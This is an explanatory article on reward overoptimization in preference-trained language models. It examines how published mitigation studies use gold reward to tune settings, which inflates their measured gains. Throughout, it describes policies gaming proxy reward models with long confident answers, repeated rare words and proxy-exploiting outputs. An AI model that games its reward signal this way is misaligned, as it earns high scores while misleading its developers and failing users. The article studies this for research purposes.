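# Gold-reward leakage when tuning mitigations for reward overoptimization

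## What are gold rewards, proxy rewards and overoptimization?

Reward overoptimization is a failure that occurs when people train a system to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. At first the score and the quality rise together, but with more training the score keeps rising while the quality falls. Language models are prone to it because developers train them partly to score well with a second model, which predicts how much people will like an answer and is sometimes wrong.

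Measuring the harm requires knowing the true quality of each answer, but asking people to rate every answer costs too much. Researchers usually treat the scores of a large reward model as the truth instead. They call these scores the gold reward. The proxy reward is the imperfect score that training pushes up. Researchers can then test remedies by measuring how much gold reward each one preserves.

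The same convenience can lead to error. Most mitigations have settings, and researchers can choose them using the gold reward, which a developer training a real product would not have. "Gold-reward leakage" is a descriptive name for this, modelled on "data leakage" in machine learning, where information from a test set slips into training. Related fields use the terms "oracle selection" or "online tuning".

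### How preferences train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which makes it better at continuing text than at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which responds to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers use some version of the method that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

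The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these answers, which covered about 13,000 training prompts.

Next comes the reward model. For a set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and each ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons between pairs. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity small, on average, over all the pairs:

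$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The difference between two rewards therefore represents the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they weren't trained on with 69.6% accuracy.

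The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. This avoids the expense of labeling, but it also means that nobody checks the answers against what people want while the policy changes.

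Best-of-*n* sampling optimizes against the same reward model without further training. The policy generates *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Increasing *n* optimizes more strongly against the reward model.

Preference training is one of several methods developers now use on a model after its initial training. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The problem with proxies is clearest in preference training, where no program can check the answer.

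### The curve that rises and falls

Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect target. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being helpful, and rare words that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model favours them. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

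To say how far optimization has gone, researchers use the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the trained policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In practice, one estimates the distance by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies give them. The distance is measured in nats and is zero for identical policies. For best-of-*n* sampling, the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives a distance of about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

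Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how true quality changes along this axis. Using human labels would have taken a great many of them, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Instead, they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They held out a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They made every proxy smaller than the gold model because a real reward model is also a simplification of the people it imitates. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters (6 billion in some runs) against a proxy,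 using PPO or best-of-*n* sampling, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy reward climbed throughout. The gold reward, which the researchers had shifted so that the initial policy averaged zero, rose to a peak and then declined. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. For example, one riddle in the paper is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a respectable gold score. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

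Later studies have kept this design and changed the model sizes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used one with 32 billion, which compares two stories and picks the better one.

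In all of these studies, the gold reward is itself only an approximation of what people want. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on orderings of stories derived from Reddit votes, and it agrees with those orderings on 79% of held-out pairs. They caution that this agreement is weak evidence of how well the model scores the strange text a policy may produce late in training. Gao and colleagues noted that human labels can also miss what people intend, which a synthetic experiment cannot capture.

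### Three mitigations and the numbers they need

Any change to training or selection that is meant to prevent or delay the decline counts as a mitigation. The most common is the KL penalty, which Lambert describes as part of most implementations as of 2026. It subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from where it started. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $a$:

$$R_{\text{penalized}}(q,a) = R(q,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid q)}$$

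Someone has to choose the coefficient $\beta$. If it is too large, the policy barely improves, and if it is too small, the gold reward still declines.

A reward model ensemble replaces the single proxy with several. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, in the hope that the five would not all make the same mistake. The usual ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimization) and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

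$$R_{\mu}(q,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i(q,a)$$

$$R_{\text{WCO}}(q,a) = \min_i R_i(q,a)$$

$$R_{\text{UWO}}(q,a) = R_{\mu}(q,a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i(q,a) - R_{\mu}(q,a)\big)^2$$

Suppose that four of five models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The mean is 2, so the error still raises the combined score, while the minimum is 1. The variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the uncertainty-weighted score is 0, which is lower than all five individual scores.

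The uncertainty-weighted version needs a value for $\lambda$. The worst-case formula has nothing to tune, which Coste and colleagues count as a major advantage, but someone still picks the number of models. Under PPO, neither conservative version stopped overoptimization completely until the researchers added a small KL penalty, whose weight $\beta$ also has to be chosen.

Early stopping, the simplest mitigation, ends optimization before the gold reward declines. The number to choose is the stopping point, which can be a count of training steps, a maximum KL distance (a "KL budget") or, in best-of-*n* sampling, *n* itself. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting a KL penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping does. The choice of stopping point can change whether a method appears to work. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge that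 they had trained on gold labels to reason before its verdict, and another against the same judge off the shelf. The first policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on their scale but fell to 501 by step 460, when the second policy's rating was 542. Training the judge therefore looks very successful if the first policy is stopped at its peak, but slightly harmful if both are stopped at step 460.

### Labels, selection and the final score

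An experiment of this kind can put its gold reward to three uses, and it helps to keep them apart.

One use of the gold model is to label the data that proxy models train on. It replaces the paid annotators that a real developer would have. Researchers can make the labels more realistic, as Coste and colleagues did by flipping a quarter of them at random to mimic human disagreement.

The researcher also uses the gold model to score the finished policy, which is the reason for having one. A developer has no measure this precise, but the score gives the policy no unfair help, because nothing about the policy depends on the result.

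The remaining use is selection. The researcher trains with several values of $\beta$ or $\lambda$, or saves the policy at many points along one run, looks at the gold reward of each, and keeps the best. Now the gold reward shapes the policy that goes on to receive the gold score. *Gold-reward leakage is this use of gold reward for selection, in an experiment that imitates a deployment where no gold reward would be available to select with.*

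*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses KL coefficients of 0.02 and 0.03 because learning with them showed some improvement on the gold reward model. A developer could not have chosen them that way, so this is leakage, though it is modest and openly reported. Aouad and colleagues describe human preferences as a gold reward that is "never observed", but in their main experiment they set the *n* of best-of-*n* sampling where the observed gold reward peaks. This is not leakage, because they are asking how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support at most, and the peak is the right thing to measure for that. Quoting the peak as the gain a developer should expect would be leakage, since the developer would still have to find the right *n*.

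### What a real deployment has

Whether a selection step counts as leakage thus depends on what the developer could have known. Developers have limited preference data, such as InstructGPT's rankings, and can hold some of it out for checks. They can compute the proxy reward for every saved version of the policy with very little compute, but it is misleading when the policy is overoptimized. They can also collect human ratings of finished models, but these are slow, expensive and noisy.

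Two OpenAI papers from 2021 show how researchers have limited KL distance in practice. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* chose the KL coefficient in what it called an ad-hoc way, aiming for a range of KL distance that seemed reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs. *WebGPT*, which trained a question-answering system with a web browser, stopped reinforcement learning at a KL budget. The researchers compared "a couple of" budgets by human evaluation for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, and used the results to guide the budgets for the two smaller models. They said they used human evaluations sparingly in tuning because they were noisy and expensive.

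Gold scores are much more plentiful in synthetic experiments. Raychev and colleagues had gold ratings for a policy every ten training steps, usually 47 snapshots per run. Aouad and colleagues evaluated on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, for a total of more than a million answers with gold scores.

Still, developers can have limited access to something close to true reward. In a real project, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues plotted human ratings against the KL coefficient and found the best values near 0.01 to 0.02. They were selecting a setting by something close to the real objective, but people had to rate outputs for each setting. The gold budget is the number of gold-reward evaluations or true labels used to choose settings. A developer's gold budget is small, but not always zero.

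## Where does gold reward enter the tuning of published mitigations?

Researchers who test a mitigation against a gold model can query that model millions of times before they publish. The effect on their results depends on which settings they choose with it, and on whether they tune the baseline with it in the same way.

### Choosing the penalty by its final gold score

In their main PPO experiment, Coste and colleagues compare a single reward model with three kinds of ensemble: the mean, worst-case optimization and uncertainty-weighted optimization. They state in the figure caption that each method gets the KL penalty with the best final performance. Final performance means gold reward after 3,000 PPO steps, so this is oracle selection. With clean labels, the best coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 for all four methods. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, it was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01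 for the other three.

The rule does not favour the ensembles over the single reward model, because it was applied to both. The chosen coefficients also hardly differ. Fixing $\beta$ at 0.01 throughout would have changed only the mean's result with noisy labels, making it worse. A developer might have started from 0.01 anyway, since human raters of InstructGPT's outputs preferred coefficients close to it. It would only be a starting point, though, because the right coefficient depends on the scale of the reward.

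The leakage matters more for another of their claims, that a conservative ensemble with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimization without reducing performance. A penalty of 0.01 was enough for worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2 for the same effect and lost a good deal of gold reward in the process. All of these observations come from gold curves, so a developer who sees only the proxy reward could not tell whether 0.01 is enough or 0.2 is needed.

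Coste and colleagues also published their sweeps, which are better evidence than the main figure. At every KL penalty they tried, the two conservative ensembles matched or beat the average final gold reward of the single models, and the gap was widest at small penalties. This result would therefore hold even if a developer chose a poor penalty.

The other settings follow the same pattern. For best-of-*n* sampling, the figure uses a variance weight $\lambda$ of 0.5, which the researchers found "most performant". They also found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well, so it may not need tuning. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three and about as well as ensembles of five, and the main experiments use five. In a further test, the researchers raised the label noise to 35% with $\beta$ at 0.01, and the ensembles kept their advantage. They do not say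 whether they tried other coefficients at that noise level.

They are less clear about $\lambda$ under PPO. The table of win rates lists 0.5 for both PPO and best-of-*n* sampling, but their analysis of how much ensemble members disagree during PPO uses 0.1. They do not explain the difference, which matters little if performance is as insensitive to $\lambda$ as their sweep suggests.

The single-model baseline is well chosen. It averages the results of optimizing separately against each of the five reward models in the ensemble. Some of those models led to overoptimization and others did not, and their loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss was among those that did not lead to overoptimization. A developer with one reward model therefore has no easy way to know whether it is a good one, and the average is a fair estimate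 of what to expect.

### The length of the run is also a setting

The best-known results from the same study are for ensembles under best-of-*n* sampling, which gained about 30% in gold reward with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Both gains were measured at *n* = 12,500, which is about 8.4 nats of KL distance. Computing time prevented a larger *n*, since generating that many answers to 1,000 prompts and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

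Nobody tuned *n* on the gold reward, but the choice of *n* still affects the comparison. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe at these values of *n* until they added label noise. So with noisy labels, the single-model baseline is probably past its peak at *n* = 12,500, and part of the 75% probably comes from its decline.

Suppose a single model's gold reward peaks at 1.0 when *n* is 500 and falls to 0.8 by 12,500, while an ensemble's climbs to 1.4 and stays there. The ensemble is 75% ahead at *n* = 12,500, but 40% ahead of the single model's peak. Someone who knew where that peak was would have no reason to draw 12,500 answers when using the single model.

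Percentage gains in reward also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every gold score in this example would turn the 75% into 33% without changing a single answer. Win rates avoid this problem because they only count how often one method's gold score beats another's on the same prompt. Coste and colleagues also report that at *n* = 12,500, uncertainty-weighted optimization beat the single models 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. These win rates are nearly equal, although the percentage gains were 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. One possible reason is that noisy labels lower the single model's average, so a similar absolute gain makes a larger percentage.

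The data needed to find the baseline's peak already existed. To estimate gold reward for every *n* at once, the researchers scored each answer to a prompt with both models and ranked the $N$ answers by proxy reward, from worst to best. If $g_i$ is the gold score of the answer at rank $i$, the estimate for a given *n* is a weighted sum of the gold scores:

$$\hat{R}_n = w_n g_n + w_{n+1}\, g_{n+1} + \dots + w_N\, g_N, \qquad w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

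The weight $w_i$ is the chance that the answer at rank $i$ wins a random draw of *n* answers, which requires the other $n-1$ answers to come from the $i-1$ ranked below it. With four answers and *n* = 2, for example, the best answer wins half of the draws, the second best a third and the third best a sixth. The same 12.5 million gold scores therefore give the whole curve, which the published figures plot. The headline percentages come from its right-hand end.

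Coste and colleagues made a similar choice in their PPO experiments. Most ran for 3,000 steps, but those with the largest reward models, at 1.3 billion parameters, ran for 6,000 because the policy changed more slowly. They report that the gap between single models and ensembles was clearer after the longer run. They also show the 3,000-step result, but the example illustrates how the measured benefit can depend on the length of a run, as it did for Raychev and colleagues' trained judge.

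Comparing methods at a fixed, long budget can reasonably be defended. A developer without gold reward does not know when to stop training, so a method whose gold reward stays stable is more useful than one whose gold reward peaks equally high and then falls. Coste and colleagues make this argument from a 10,000-step run with noisy labels, in which the ensembles' gold reward remained stable, and conclude that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. That would help a developer, but the run used a KL penalty of 0.01, which they had selected by gold reward at 3,000 steps.

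### Proxy points and the score that locates them

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) made gold reward part of the mitigation itself in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They found the proxy point, the value of the proxy reward beyond which gold reward starts to fall, and then trained the policy to reach but not exceed that value.

They used GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The proxy reward had two components. METEOR measures how closely the line matches what the person in the transcript said, allowing for synonyms. The intent score comes from a classifier and rewards a line for being the same kind of utterance as the original, such as a question. For the gold reward, they averaged six automatic metrics, three for word overlap and three for the variety of the text. They chose this combination so that overoptimization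 would occur with both components, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences.

To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with five random seeds for each and no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They recorded METEOR, intent and the evaluation score throughout these ten runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation score from the other two, ignoring regions with little data. The highest point on the surface gave thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Because the two components are correlated, this pair differs from the peaks found for each component separately, and it worked better in later training.

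The most successful version of the method then solves a constrained problem. The policy stays as close as it can to where it started while the average reward $v_i$ from each component equals its threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi_1, \xi_2}\ \Big[ -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{2} \xi_i \big(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big) \Big]$$

Each $\xi_i$ is a weight that changes during training. When a component is below its threshold, its weight rises and training pushes the component up harder. When it is above its threshold, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the component back down.

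This version finished training with the highest evaluation score of the five methods the researchers compared, which included ordinary PPO with fixed weights on the two components. The researchers had used the same score to find the thresholds. The data had separate validation and test sets, but they do not say which set they used to find the thresholds and which for the final scores.

To make the comparison fair, they gave ordinary PPO the best pair of fixed weights from ten initial runs, matching the ten runs that had produced the proxy points. This equalizes the number of training runs but may not equalize the gold budget, because they measured the evaluation score many times within each run that located the proxy points and do not say how often they measured it in the runs that tuned the baseline. They also do not say which score they used to choose the baseline's weights.

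Another experiment, in which the researchers moved both thresholds by 10%, shows how much the method depends on an accurate threshold. With lower thresholds, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. With higher thresholds, it overoptimized. The variance weight in Coste and colleagues' ensembles was much less sensitive, and most reasonable values worked. A developer with only a rough idea of the proxy point could expect only part of the published gain.

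Training length was also a hidden setting here. Moskovitz and colleagues tuned ordinary PPO for runs of 128,000 steps. When they trained both PPO and the constrained method for three times as long with the same settings, the constrained method was more stable. This supports their argument that fixed weights suit a particular training length, while a threshold keeps constraining the policy however long training lasts.

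They also used the Nelder–Mead algorithm to find the thresholds within a single run, which takes less compute. The algorithm keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. It trains the policy to reach a pair, measures the evaluation score, discards the worst pair and proposes a new one on the far side of the remaining two. Each attempt can take at most an eighth of the run, so a run has room for at least eight. This reached a strong final score in 256,000 steps, far fewer than the other approach needs across all its runs. They warn that the range of achievable thresholds in their task was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been decent. In this version the gold reward steers the policy during training, instead of only being used to pick a coefficient afterwards.

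Moskovitz and colleagues write that every method they consider, constrained or not, needs at least minimal access to the true objective, and they suggest that a well-funded developer could occasionally pause training and ask human raters. For such a developer, these queries are a legitimate gold budget. But the published experiments replace the raters with deterministic automatic metrics that cost almost nothing, and the researchers report the number of training steps but not the number of queries. The method's cost to someone who has to pay for human ratings is therefore unknown.

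### Rebuilding a gold-tuned method as a baseline

When other researchers adopt such a method as a baseline, they have to choose its threshold again. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared their mitigation with five others, including the constrained method. They say the constrained method identifies its proxy points "through experimentation". They do not say in the main text which score they consulted when rebuilding it, and refer readers to an appendix for details of the baselines.

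One published mitigation is based on the idea that a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. It gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training data. During reinforcement learning, a token that the data would not contain receives the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid it. The mitigation's developers used the gold model to test the underlying idea. When an answer contained only tokens that the training data supports, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons with the initial policy's answer. Agreement fell to 58.10% when the answer contained unsupported tokens.

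The experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and three sizes of proxy, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The gold reward of most baselines rose and then fell, while the new method's kept rising and ended highest. Dai and colleagues plot gold reward throughout training, so readers can compare a baseline's peak with the new method's final value. Their win rates are less informative for this comparison because they use each method's final policy, and a baseline's gold reward may have been falling for a while by then.

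The constrained baseline kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Policies with the same proxy reward can have quite different gold rewards, so a threshold on the proxy does not determine the quality of the answers. Dai and colleagues conclude that proxy reward alone may not be enough to establish where overoptimization begins. Their result also casts some doubt on thresholds found with gold reward, since the proxy reward at which gold reward peaks in one run may not be where it peaks in the next.

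They trained with several KL penalty coefficients and found that their method kept gaining gold reward at KL distances where the penalized policies had begun to overoptimize. The conclusion therefore does not depend on one poorly chosen coefficient, although they do not report in the main text which coefficient they used for the headline comparison.

The new method has its own settings, including the weight $\alpha$ that balances the reward model's two training goals, ranking answers and predicting tokens. Another is the cut-off for unsupported tokens. The method defines these as tokens with probability zero in the training data, but a language model gives nearly every token some tiny probability, so in practice someone has to choose a probability below which a token counts as unsupported. The method would punish harmless but unusual words if the cut-off were too high and let strange text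 through if it were too low. Dai and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they chose $\alpha$ or handled the cut-off, and readers cannot tell from the published curves alone whether gold reward played a part.

### When "reward" could mean either score

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, give a much fuller account of their tuning, but one ambiguous word makes it difficult to classify. Their method, AdvPO, estimates how far the reward model's score for an answer might be wrong, without training an ensemble. It uses the reward model's last internal representation of the prompt and answer, a list of numbers $e(x,y)$. The uncertainty is

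$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M_D^{-1}\, e(x,y)}$$

The matrix $M_D$ summarizes the representations of all the answers in the reward model's training data. The uncertainty $U$ is larger for answers that resemble them less. AdvPO then trains the policy against the most pessimistic reward function consistent with this uncertainty.

The constant *b* sets how pessimistic the method is. If it is too small, the range of reward functions may not include the true one, and if it is too large, the policy learns little. The theory does not give a usable value, so Zhang and colleagues treat $B = b^2$ as a setting and try 1, 5, 10 and 15. Every 100 training steps, they record the policy's average reward on a set of validation prompts, and they keep the checkpoint with the highest average from each run. They then choose the value of *B* that steadies the uncertainty late in training and whose checkpoint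 has the highest validation reward.

The researchers do not say whether the validation reward is the proxy or the gold reward. Both were available in their synthetic experiment. Each run lasted 1,500 steps, which gives 15 checkpoints, or 60 across the four values of *B*. If the validation reward was the gold reward, they picked the best of 60 candidates using the same reward they would then use to evaluate it. If it was the proxy reward, the selection used no gold reward but would have put the baseline at a disadvantage, because under ordinary PPO the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward tends to be one of the most overoptimized. The published curves for this experiment show gold and proxy reward throughout training, so the choice of checkpoint does not affect them, but the choice of *B* does.

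In the synthetic experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient to 0 for both AdvPO and the PPO baseline to provoke the most severe overoptimization, citing Coste and colleagues as precedent. This is a good way to test whether AdvPO can restrain a policy that would otherwise overoptimize severely. A developer would also want to know how AdvPO compares with a sensible KL penalty, but the synthetic curves don't show this because AdvPO had a tuned safeguard and PPO had none.

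The second AdvPO experiment used human preference data and set the KL coefficient to 0.05 for both AdvPO and PPO. The paper does not explain how that value was chosen. There was no gold model, so the validation reward presumably came from the learned reward model, which would make the selection gold-free. The final judging was also separate from selection. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, AdvPO's answer beat PPO's in 75% of comparisons and lost in 18%. On a dataset of assistant conversations, it won 31% and lost 20%, and the rest were ties. Of the results in the four studies, these are the least exposed to gold-reward leakage, though they rest on 100 prompts for the summaries and 200 for the conversations.

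The selection rules still differ. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. For AdvPO, they kept one with high validation reward and no continuous increase in uncertainty, since such an increase can signal overoptimization. They could have applied the same condition to PPO, because they had computed the uncertainty of PPO's answers in the synthetic experiment. Some of AdvPO's lead over PPO may therefore come from the better stopping rule and some from the training method, and the published comparison does not separate the two effects.

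In one case, the selection favored a competing method. Zhang and colleagues implemented two versions of a lightweight ensemble, built from small add-on modules to a single model, and reported the better result for each dataset. AdvPO still won 65.5% of comparisons against it on the conversations and 84% on the summaries, so these results, if anything, understate its lead over that baseline. In their account of the experiments, they give no value or selection rule for the weight of the uncertainty penalty (corresponding to $\lambda$) in the ensemble baselines.

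Zhang and colleagues also used gold reward to test whether their uncertainty estimate rises as the gap between proxy and gold reward grows. The correlation was 0.984 on the conversations and 0.994 on the summaries. For an ensemble of three smaller reward models, it was 0.787 on the conversations and −0.594 on the summaries, where the ensemble's uncertainty tended to fall as the gap grew. Checking a warning signal this way is a proper use of a gold model. But the sign of the ensemble's correlation differed between the two datasets, and a developer with new data and no gold reward could not tell which sign to expect.

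### The four studies side by side

The table separates Zhang and colleagues' two experiments, because they differ in whether a gold reward was available.

| Study | Settings | Score behind the choice | Treatment of the baseline | What the researchers disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | KL coefficient; variance weight; budget of 12,500 answers or 3,000 steps | Gold reward for the coefficient and variance weight; computing cost for the number of answers | Best KL coefficient by the same rule; same budget | The selection rule, and sweeps over coefficient, variance weight and ensemble size |
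| Moskovitz and colleagues | Two proxy points | The evaluation score that also ranks the methods | Best fixed weights from ten runs, matching the ten runs for the proxy points | The need for access to the true objective, but no count of queries |
| Dai and colleagues | Weight on token prediction; cut-off for unsupported tokens; proxy point of the constrained baseline | Unstated in the main text | Several KL coefficients in a separate comparison; proxy point "through experimentation" | Gold curves for all methods, but no selection rule in the main text |
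| Zhang and colleagues, synthetic | Pessimism setting *B*, from four values; checkpoint | Stability of the uncertainty, and a validation reward that could be proxy or gold | PPO with the KL penalty switched off | The candidate values and selection steps, but not which reward |
| Zhang and colleagues, human preferences | *B*; checkpoint | Validation reward, presumably from the learned reward model, and uncertainty | PPO checkpoint by validation reward alone; better of two versions for one ensemble | The different checkpoint rules; no reason for the KL coefficient of 0.05 |

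## Why does tuning on gold reward inflate the measured benefit?

Tuning on gold reward can exaggerate a mitigation's benefit even when every published score is accurate. Researchers with a gold model can stop a run where its gold reward peaks, but a developer without one cannot see that peak. The best of several noisy gold scores is also partly due to luck. A method with more settings gives researchers more chances to find a high peak and to get a lucky score.

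### Finding the peak of the curve

Two short formulas describe how gold reward changed as the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments moved away from their starting point. They use $d$, the square root of the KL distance. For best-of-*n* sampling and for reinforcement learning, the gold reward is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

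The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formulas to measured gold scores, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the reinforcement learning fits, the same $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, while $\beta$ decreased as the proxy grew.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by how well they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-*n* formula has stronger support because, after they chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, it successfully predicted gold reward for up to 60,000.

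With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the reinforcement learning formula, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$ (a KL distance of 7.4 nats). If training continues until $d$ is twice as large, gold reward falls to 0.83. A mitigation that ends an equally long run with a gold reward of 1.30 would beat the unmitigated run by 56%. But if an oracle had stopped the unmitigated run at its peak, the mitigation would have lost by 4%.

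Both comparisons are correct, and the difference between them is the value of knowing when to stop. This value doesn't depend on the constants. If the best distance is $d^*$ and the run stops at $t$ times that distance, it keeps a share $t(1 - \log t)$ of the peak gold reward:

| Stopping point, as a multiple of the best $d$ | Share of peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 97% |
| 1 | 100% |
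| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 0% |

The curve is flat near the top, so a developer who stops within 25% of the best $d$ loses only about 3% of the gold reward. Stopping at half the best $d$ loses much less than stopping at double. In the example, the run without the mitigation scores at least 1.30 anywhere between 3.8 and 12.7 nats, so a developer whose KL budget falls in that range does as well without the mitigation as with it.

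That target is wide, but the developer doesn't know where it lies. Smaller experiments may partly help locate it. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, though they tried only two sizes.

Under the best-of-*n* formula, gold reward falls more steeply past its peak, and the whole gain is gone at twice the best $d$. Best-of-*n* sampling rarely gets that far in practice, because doubling $d$ quadruples the KL distance, which grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If gold reward peaked at 1,000 answers per prompt, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion answers per prompt. An oracle's stopping point is therefore worth more in reinforcement learning, where every training step moves the policy further.

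### A KL coefficient can act as a stopping point

Coste and colleagues used gold reward to tune a KL coefficient for each method at a fixed run length. An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that this can amount to using gold reward to choose when to stop. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several KL coefficients, and plotted gold reward against KL distance. The curves overlapped. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a shorter distance, where its gold reward matched that of an unpenalized run at the same distance.

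At any given KL distance, the penalized policies earned more proxy reward than the unpenalized one, but no more gold reward. Because the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

When a policy chooses from a fixed list of answers, the KL coefficient determines a point on the curve of true reward against KL distance. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives exactly how both quantities change with the coefficient in this case. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's initial probability by $e^{r/c}$, where $r$ is the answer's proxy reward and $c$ is the KL coefficient, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

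Suppose that there are three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Initial probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploits the proxy | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

The initial policy has an average gold reward of 0.48. A coefficient of 2 raises the average to 0.58, mostly because the good answer displaces the dull one, and a coefficient of 0.7 raises it to 0.69. At 0.25, the exploit becomes the most likely answer and the average falls to −0.05. The average rises and then falls as the coefficient decreases, and a researcher who picks the coefficient with the best gold reward gets the policy at the peak.

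Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also penalizes each update for moving far from the most recent policy, which slows the growth of KL distance from the initial policy. They did not know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

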